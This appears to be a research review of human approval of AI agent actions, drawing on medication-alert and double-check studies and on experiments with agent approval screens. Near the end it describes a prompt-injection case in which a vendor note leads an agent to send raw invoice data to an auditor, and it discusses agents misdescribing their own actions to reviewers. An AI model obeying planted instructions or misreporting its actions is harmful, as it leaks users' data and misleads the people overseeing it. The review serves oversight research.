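These rates count prescriptions that patients didn't need. They don't measure how often doctors withheld a needed antibiotic, the equivalent of a false rejection. A doctor could also have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis.

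An agent's user often has no colleague who will read their reasons for approving an action. In Claude Code, a note on an approval goes to the model. An organization could send the reasons to the owner of the affected database or to the reviewer's team, but this would probably stop working if nobody ever responded to poor reasons.

### Telling people they are accountable

In Mosier and colleagues' study, making pilots accountable didn't significantly help, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern from paired experiments on students and professional pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

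The researchers didn't assign people to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Conscientious people may both check more and feel more accountable. Participants may also have described themselves as accountable because they had checked carefully.

Still, an approval prompt can state that reviewers are accountable without making them feel accountable. A line such as "You are responsible for this action" imposes accountability by instruction, which failed with the pilots. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so a further instruction may have added little. The antibiotic prompt was more specific, since it stated which of the doctors' decisions others would see and what the record would contain.

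### When reasons become stock phrases

Hospital software often warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and asks for a reason if they go ahead. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Yet effort asymmetry predicts more canceled orders, because asking for a reason also makes approval take more effort.

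| Recorded reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 33.0% |
| Will change the dose, as the alert advises | 27.1% |
| Patient took both drugs before without trouble | 25.7% |
| No reason selected | 13.0% |
| Reason in the doctor's own words | 0.6% |
| No reasonable alternatives | 0.1% |

In the two most common reasons, the doctor promises to follow a recommendation, which can sound responsible without giving any information about the patient. These reasons may also be true, since doctors do prescribe some risky combinations and watch for problems, and many of these overrides could have been correct. Alanazi and colleagues conclude that doctors were ready to deal with the consequences in about 58% of cases, but they didn't check whether anyone monitored the patient or changed the dose.

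The researchers also grouped the reasons by theme, so the original wording may have varied more than the table shows. Even so, only 45 of the 6,551 overrides had a reason in the doctor's own words.

A hospital in Jeddah required a reason for overriding its most severe drug safety alerts. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, describe a drop-down list of reasons such as "benefit outweighs risk" and "not clinically significant". The same list appeared for drug interaction, dose and allergy alerts, so someone responding to a dose warning could also see "allergy not proven".

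The hospital got a response to all 11,350 alerts because the system required one. Junior doctors handled 81% of their alerts (4,998 of 6,168) appropriately by the researchers' criteria, so a complete set of reasons didn't mean that every decision was sound. The study had no comparison group without the list, so it can't show whether requiring a reason helped.

Choosing a reason from a list takes a few seconds, while canceling an order means finding another treatment, so going ahead was probably still easier in both hospitals. By contrast, going ahead took more work with the antibiotic prompt, and canceling didn't always require a replacement drug.

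The drug alerts also covered many combinations that doctors had good reason to prescribe. People have little incentive to write a thoughtful answer to a warning that is usually unhelpful. Most agent actions are sound too, so requiring a written reason at every approval prompt would probably produce the same stock phrases.

### Asking about the action itself

A general question such as "Could the agent be wrong?" is unlikely to help much, because people can know that a system makes mistakes and still follow it. The students in Skitka's first experiment thought the aid's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when they were right 94% of the time, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

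A question about the particular action would give reviewers more reason to examine it. Before an agent emails customers about a price increase, the interface could ask how many people will receive the message or who approved the new price. Software could check the reviewer's answer about the number of recipients and reject a stock phrase, but it would be harder to check whether the reviewer understood why the number mattered.

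Reviewers can also answer a specific question correctly and still miss the fault. Someone who correctly counts the recipients may overlook a wrong price, much as a checklist can draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. An experiment could test whether such questions improve judgment by comparing a plain prompt, a required reason for approval, and a question about the action.

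## Re-entry, delays and hard stops in medication ordering

Hospitals have run large trials of steps that, before a decision goes through, require someone to click, wait or type an answer that software can check. Doctors encounter these steps when they order drugs, tests or procedures through an *order-entry system*, a program that checks each order before passing it on.

In hospitals, software flags problems in orders that people write, which reverses the roles in agent approval, where a person has to catch the agent's mistakes. But medication alerts and approval prompts both interrupt busy people many times, usually over actions that turn out to be fine.

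### How the system warns doctors and pharmacists

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the system at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. If the combination could kill the patient, the doctor must discontinue the interacting drug to proceed. If it is likely to cause serious injury, the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a list. For less serious interactions, the software shows a notice without interrupting the doctor.

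A *hard stop* is an alert that the doctor can't click through, and a *soft stop* is one that the doctor can. Designers can make a soft stop harder to pass by asking for a click to confirm a detail, keeping the confirm button inactive for a few seconds, making the doctor retype the patient's identifying details, or requiring a password that only a pharmacist can give out. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses the term "nearly hard stop" for an alert that blocks the order unless the doctor justifies it by a deliberately inconvenient method.

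In US hospitals, a pharmacist gives nearly every order a second check before anyone dispenses the drug, considering the dose and the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*. Software can also warn the pharmacist about drug interactions. Hospitals make exceptions when waiting for the pharmacist could harm the patient. Most AI agents have no equivalent second reviewer, so an action runs as soon as the user approves it.

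### Why an override isn't necessarily a mistake

Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. But experts who compared the overrides with guidelines and patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

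| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

The range for drug interactions is so wide that an average would mean little. Hospitals set their alerts to go off at different levels of risk, and each research team wrote its own criteria for an appropriate override. The review's ranges are also inexact. One of the included studies judged only 12% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, which is below the review's range.

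An alert can be correct about two drugs and still be unhelpful for a particular patient, such as one who has taken both for years. Overriding it is a mistake only if the order is wrong for that patient.

Slight and colleagues' figures show how a high override rate can coexist with fairly good judgment. Doctors overrode about 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts, and experts considered 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. At those rates, every 100 alerts would lead to 60 overrides, about 19 of them inappropriate. If the other 40 orders all deserved to be canceled, the doctors would have stopped 40 of the 59 bad orders, or about 68%. This estimate is rough because some of the canceled orders may have been sound, which would lower the percentage, and because the sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often.

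An override that is appropriate when the doctor makes it can also become a lapse if the doctor doesn't follow up. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). If an override counts as appropriate only when the promised monitoring happens, the share of appropriate overrides in Slight and colleagues' sample drops from 68% to 43%. Similarly, someone could approve an agent's change to a database, intending to check the backup afterward, and never check it.

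Accepting an alert's advice is ambiguous too. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for people with kidney disease and preselected an order. Doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed from the alert.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Researchers can avoid some of these judgments by studying clear-cut mistakes, such as ordering for the wrong patient. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a case in which a clinician ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after confusing the baby's record with the mother's.

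In many wrong-patient orders, the doctor places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The *retract-and-reorder* measure searches the hospital's records for this sequence. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested it on 223 such events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They did this by phoning the doctors soon after the events, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

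With this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that doctors at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 in every 100,000. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, so hospitals that relied on staff to report these errors were missing nearly all of them.

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (The Hospitalist, 2015) points out that the retract-and-reorder measure captures only errors that the doctor notices and corrects. If a new prompt reduces retract-and-reorder events, doctors may therefore be making fewer errors, or they may be noticing fewer of the errors they make. They could notice fewer if confirming the patient's identity made them less likely to look again.

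In a report published by AHRQ (2022), the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, researchers tested alerts about what a drug was for. They predicted that successful alerts would lead doctors to catch more of their own wrong-drug and wrong-patient errors, raising the count from 158 to 196 per 100,000 orders. Whether a rise in this count is a good sign therefore depends on whether the prompt is meant to prevent errors or reveal them.

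Agent logs contain similar traces. A user who approves an email and then has the agent send a correction to someone else has probably noticed a mistake. Counting such reversals would take none of the reviewers' time, but it would miss errors that users never discover.

### Clicking, waiting and retyping

Adelman and colleagues ran a randomized trial of two ways to check a patient's identity. They assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. The second had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The third ordered as usual.

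Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a forced delay at five emergency departments in New York City. At the start of each session, a box displayed the patient's name, birth date and record number, and the doctor couldn't confirm them for 2.5 seconds. A smaller project at a Bronx hospital, described in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), made doctors type the patient's initials and year of birth. The system allowed one retry in case of a typo and blocked the order after a second error.

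| Step before ordering | Comparison | Change in wrong-patient orders | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click (Adelman and colleagues) | Randomized | 16% lower odds | During the seven-month trial |
| Retyping (Adelman and colleagues) | Randomized | 40% lower odds | During the seven-month trial |
| Confirming after 2.5 seconds (Green and colleagues) | Before and after | 30% fewer, then 24.8% fewer | At once, then after two years |
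| Retyping (Bronx hospital) | Before and after | 35% fewer | First eight weeks |

Retyping clearly reduced errors more than clicking did in the randomized trial. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.50 to 0.71 with retyping and 0.72 to 0.98 with clicking, so clicking may have had almost no effect. Dividing one odds ratio by the other suggests that retyping led to about 29% fewer errors than clicking.

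The likely reason is that software can check what people type. A doctor who has Mr. Garcia in mind but Mr. Lopez's record open will type Mr. Garcia's initials, which don't match the record, so the order screen will stay closed. A doctor who copies the initials from the open record will get through, but has at least looked at whose record it is. A doctor can click to confirm without recalling the patient's initials or looking at the name on the record.

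The effect of the forced delay falls between the other two in size, but the studies took place in different hospitals and Green and colleagues didn't randomize anyone. They also introduced the box and the delay together, so the wait itself may have contributed little. Before-and-after studies tend to produce more favorable results than randomized trials. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of medication alerts, found improved prescribing in 50 of 56 before-and-after studies and 8 of 13 randomized trials.

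Green and colleagues compared emergency department patients with patients elsewhere in the hospital, and the immediate improvement was still present in that comparison. The two-year result is encouraging because habituation should have weakened the effect by then. But staff and software also change over two years, so that result is weaker evidence than the immediate improvement.

The Bronx result is the least certain. Wrong-patient orders fell from about 6.1 a week to 4. If both figures cover eight weeks, there were 49 such orders before and 32 after, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

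### What a few seconds cost

Doctors looked at Green and colleagues' box for an average of 4.2 seconds, which added only about 2.1 minutes to a shift, according to NEJM Journal Watch. But wrong-patient orders were already rare, at 2.0 per 1,000 orders without the box and 1.4 with it. Green and colleagues calculate that preventing one took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. At 4.2 seconds each, that is nearly 1,300 boxes, almost all of them shown to doctors who had the right patient.

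The time spent looks even harder to justify given the measured benefit. Every error counted was one the doctor would have corrected within minutes anyway, and only 21% of the retracted orders were for medication. The time is well spent mainly if the same step also prevents errors that nobody would have noticed. That is plausible because both kinds of error begin with the same slip, but the measure can't confirm it.

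Hospitals may be able to get similar benefits without interrupting anyone. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a wrong-patient order at a group of children's hospitals were 40% lower when the record included the patient's photograph. That matches the effect of retyping in Adelman and colleagues' trial. But the photograph study was not randomized, and patients with photographs may differ from those without in ways the statistical adjustment missed.

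Having the reviewer retype a detail seems most useful when an agent might act on the wrong thing, such as deleting the production database instead of the test copy. The designer has to choose a detail that would expose the error. If the agent is about to send Marta Lind the draft contract instead of the final one, typing her name would only confirm the recipient. Typing the file name might reveal the mistake, if the reviewer types the name of the file they meant to send and doesn't copy it from the screen.

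### Required responses and passwords

An alert about a drug interaction is harder to answer than a question about a patient's name, and requiring a response to it may have no effect. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested this with 1,963 clinicians in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010). The alert warned against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause bleeding. Half had to respond to the alert, and the other half saw a standard alert that required no response.

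Clinicians who had to respond dropped the drug after 25% of alerts, compared with 28% for those who didn't have to. The trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it found no evidence that requiring a response helped. The clinicians already knew which drug they were ordering, so responding didn't make them look at anything new, whereas typing a patient's initials might.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan used a much stricter check. A doctor who ordered two drugs that should not be combined had to phone a pharmacist for a password to override the alert, then enter it and select a reason. The password changed every day. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of these alerts. Doctors canceled the order in 59 of 170 cases and obtained the password in the other 111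 (65.3%).

An override rate of 65% after a phone call is surprisingly high, and falls within the range for ordinary alerts in Poly and colleagues' review. Nasuhara and colleagues argue that these doctors must have known about the danger, because phoning a pharmacist is a deliberate act. They found no harm from the interactions in the patients' records, so many of the overrides were probably sound. With only 111 overrides, though, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%.

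The doctors' choices also varied with the drugs. They went ahead in 35 of 43 cases involving two common kinds of cholesterol drug, but canceled all five orders listed for an antifungal with certain blood pressure drugs. These numbers are too small to prove that the doctors were weighing the risks, and the hospital had no comparison group of doctors who saw an ordinary alert. It also didn't record what the pharmacists told the doctors, so any benefit could have come from the advice rather than the trouble of getting a password.

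The researchers had to work from 1,449 logged alerts to reach the count of 170. Some doctors pressed "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found that they had canceled the order, and entered it again. Others canceled, reconsidered, and phoned for the password. If the researchers had counted each alert separately, these temporary cancellations would have looked like successes. Counting each rejection in an agent's log could be misleading in the same way if a user rejects an action and then approves a nearly identical one a minute later.

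### A near-hard stop that delayed treatment

In another trial, with 1,981 clinicians, Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was much harder to get past. The alert concerned the interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few interactions "that have been shown to matter".

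When a clinician in the test group ordered both drugs, the system displayed a window saying it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could either state in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or bypass the computer by calling the pharmacist. The control group had the hospital's usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist called the clinician about the combination.

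Clinicians with the near-hard stop dropped the drug after 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. Trials of alerts seldom find an effect this large. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm.

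The same board had initially hesitated to approve the trial because it thought the alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

The trial's main measure couldn't have revealed the problem, because it counted every order that the clinician didn't repeat within 10 minutes as a "desired response", even if the patient needed the drug. Some patients do need both drugs, and about 300 a year at the hospitals received them. In agent-approval terms, the near-hard stop greatly increased rejections, but the results don't separate correct rejections from false ones. The 10-minute limit could also have counted a clinician who reached the pharmacist after 15 minutes as having dropped the drug.

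If clinicians in the test group had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped about 85 more orders, and the four known delays amount to roughly one for every 21 of these. Whether that rate of delay is acceptable depends on how many serious bleeds the other 81 orders would have caused, which the response rates don't show. In the review of medication alerts, 10 of the 13 randomized trials didn't report what happened to patients.

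Hard stops on agents pose the same problem. The "never" rules in Yan's experiment also blocked some actions that the task required. A blocked command usually causes some delay and annoyance, but it could do real damage if the agent is trying to restore a failed payment system. A complete block makes the most sense for actions that nobody should ever need in a hurry. For other actions, the reviewer needs a quick way to override the block, and the designer needs to track what happens to the delayed work.

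### Independent and primed double checks

Hospitals also ask a second person to check some decisions, most often when nurses give medicines. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the original order before learning what the first nurse prepared. In a *primed* check, the first nurse states the drug and dose and the second only has to agree, as when the first holds up a syringe and asks, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, right?"

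Nearly all double checks in practice seem to be primed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the research, cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and gave detailed instructions, but nurses did one for only 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

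The required double checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, but only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when they didn't have to, nearly always with a primed check. These had fewer errors than other doses in the optional group (29 per 100 compared with 37). Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for help, so nurses may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. Or the doses may have differed in some way the researchers didn't adjust for.

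Independent checks were too rare for the observations to show whether they work, and earlier research doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, another review, found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm, and only three of its studies reported whether they had separated independent checks from primed ones. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses in a simulation caught more errors than one but still missed many.

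In a larger simulation trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check. They caught 66.3% of the errors alone and 77.7% with the second check, which added about 5 minutes to each set of medicines.

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and missed errors independently, together they would catch about 89%. The pairs caught far fewer. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to spot, so a second nurse misses the same ones. People also relax when they know someone else will check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when working alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

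The second check did not reliably help these newer nurses (67.0% with it and 73.0% without). Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5% with it. Oddly, they had done worse than the newer nurses when checking alone, which left them more room to improve. The trial was a simulation with many planted errors, so nurses might catch fewer with either method on a real ward, where they expect errors less.

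Someone reviewing an agent's action almost always does a primed check, because they see the agent's answer in the prompt and then judge whether it is right. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the action has even more reason to agree. An organization could hide the first decision until the second reviewer has made one. For a bank transfer, it could also have the second reviewer enter the amount and account number from the original invoice, so that software can compare them with the agent's. This comparison works only when the reviewer has a source other than the agent.

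## What the approval screen shows

A response option is useful only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong, and sometimes the screen gives no sign of it. A user who sees only that an agent wants to send an ordinary file to an approved person has no reason to edit, comment or refuse. If missing information is a common cause of poor review, designers may gain more by changing what the prompt displays than by adding response options.

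### When nothing in the request looks wrong

Hossain and colleagues give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

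The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier and what the user said at the start. The researchers call this a *cumulative* violation. In a *local* violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, the reviewer can see the problem in the request itself.

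More response options wouldn't help much here. The recipient and the file name are correct, so the user has no reason to press an edit button. Requiring the user to answer a question about the recipient wouldn't reveal the problem either.

### Four screens with the same two buttons

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the display matters by testing 80 volunteers on four screens that all offered the same choice, approve or deny. Each volunteer used one screen for 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set.

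The simplest screen had a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file name and recipient. A third also had the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The last screen contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequences. It quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact transfer, and put a statement of the consequence just above the buttons. For the auditor's file, the statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation, so reviewers had to compare it with the restriction themselves. They could also open the logged events behind the statement.

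The table gives the results, with *d′* and *c* calculated from the pooled approval rates.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | *d′* | *c* | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

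People whose approval screen stated a request's consequence approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw only a short description. They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the other group.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the information at all. Organizing it around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the log may work just as well. Reviewers who read the log took about five seconds longer per decision, and that difference was slightly more certain.

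### Better judgment or more caution

Sensitivity rose with each more informative screen, but the criterion fell each time too, so people also became readier to refuse whatever they saw.

People who saw the stated consequence caught 76% of the unsafe requests, compared with 45% for people who saw the short description, but they also wrongly refused more sound requests. If they had wrongly refused only 8.3% of sound requests, as people with the short description did, they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe ones at their higher sensitivity. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore remain.

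The evidence for greater caution is stronger than the evidence for better judgment. Between the simplest screen and the last, *d′* rose by 0.52, with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 1.06. The criterion fell by 0.57, with an interval of about 0.30 to 0.84. Both intervals are calculated as if the decisions were independent, but each person made 12, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

It isn't obvious why more information would make people more cautious. The two fuller screens reminded people what the user had forbidden, which may have led them to expect a violation. They also contained more details that could look suspicious. Hossain and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

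In ordinary use, far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, and the prevalence effect would probably lead people to approve more requests of both kinds. If the rates in the table still held, replacing the short description with the stated consequence would stop about 6 more unsafe actions and about 57 more sound ones among 1,000 requests, 20 of them unsafe. At the median times, it would also add more than four and a half hours of review. A company might accept that for payments or outgoing data, but would be unlikely to accept it for every command a coding agent runs.

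The consequence statement showed no benefit over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through several files. The researchers suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

### What current prompts show

Most products give reviewers much less than a log. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compared the runtime approvals of 15 agent products and found that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. By default, the general-purpose agent Manus gives no context when it asks whether to allow an action.

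Some agents have better displays, mostly for file edits and whole plans. Claude Code shows the changed lines when it asks to edit a file, and the coding agent Devin presents plans and code changes for review. According to the survey, these richer displays don't accompany the command-by-command approvals that users see most often.

In the example from Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code prompt contains the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a notice that the command requires approval. This resembles the second screen in the experiment, which showed exact arguments. The user can scroll back to see the agent's earlier steps, but has to work out which one matters.

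Of the 290 problem reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved users complaining about prompts that showed a command, such as `make clean`, but not what it would do to their files. The paper argues that such prompts, and the large number of them, push people toward "always allow".

The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied cared about whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterward what had happened. A user can't learn any of this from a raw command alone.

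### A clearer display can raise confidence without catching more errors

Giving people more information can also backfire. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's *trace*, the record of its plan, actions, reasons and screenshots. Each study used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the last two, participants judged finished answers rather than pending actions, but they still had to spot mistakes in the agent's work.

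In the first study, people had the full trace and still missed errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

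The researchers then tried three ways to summarize the agent's work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

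People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make because looking up ticket prices, adding them up and comparing the total with the price of a pass is a sensible plan even if one of the ticket prices is a guess. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar behavior among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

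For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| Measure | Original trace | New display |
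|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught errors faster with the new display but didn't catch more of them. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original trace.

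The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. An organization that asks for a second opinion whenever a reviewer is unsure would lose a useful sign of error.

These results rest on few judgments, with only 11 accepted wrong answers for each display. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes it. Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

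Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the display's contents by hand, following the agent's own account of its work, as an automatic summary might. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside it. The researchers suspect that these check marks contributed to the false confidence.

In the study of four approval screens, by contrast, people's confidence matched their results better as the screens became more informative. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.210 to 0.143. That score also improves when people get more decisions right, so it doesn't isolate how well their confidence matched their results. The consequence statements in that study were always correct, whereas the check marks could repeat the agent's mistakes, which could explain why the statements made people's confidence more accurate and the check marks distorted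 it.

### A passing test can have the same effect

Programmers often rely on an even shorter summary, the result of an automatic test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the provided checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

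People failed to fix the fault in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a fault as when they fixed one. Everyone had the same checks, so we can't tell from this study how much of this confidence came from the passing result.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where people fixed the fault and 3.49 where they missed it. People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the fault (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. An approval interface could ask for the same rating after high-stakes decisions, but reviewers might inflate it if a low rating meant more work.

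### Summaries and raw evidence

A summary saves the reviewer from reading a log, but it can be wrong, and the reviewer may believe it anyway. One remedy is to show the evidence without the conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this work.

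The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdict was right for about 60% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

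People shown only the quotations did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right but did harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't reliably improve. The screen had warned people that the assistant could be mistaken, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the harm.

The assistant had chosen the quotations, so they weren't entirely raw evidence. People who saw only the assistant's search results did about as well as people with no help. The useful display therefore showed selected quotations without a conclusion, and people could check each one against its source.

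When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the pool of participants had gained practice, people without help had become much more accurate, and the quotations no longer made a reliable difference. The fullest version, which included the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy. A display that helps new reviewers may be useless or harmful to experienced ones, so a company would have to keep testing it.

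Help from an AI can also make people more likely to approve unsafe plans. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on a range of oversight tasks, including whether an agent's plan was safe. Without help, the most common answer among three raters was correct for 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% when raters saw several possible answers with short reasons, and to 84.9% when an AI split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers.

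Accuracy on safe plans rose at the same time, as one would expect if the help made people less cautious. In the study of four approval screens, people had shifted the other way, toward caution. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But in both studies, the display seems to have changed how readily people approved as well as how well they judged.

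### Who writes the summary

If the agent writes the description on its own approval prompt, the description can repeat the agent's mistake. In the invoice example, an agent that had followed the planted instructions might describe `report.csv` as the summary totals the user wanted, which would give the reviewer a misleading reason to approve.

To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues designed separate software that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which data went into each file. It never uses the agent's account of what it did. In a test without human reviewers, this monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and marked the other 6 as lacking enough evidence. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions.

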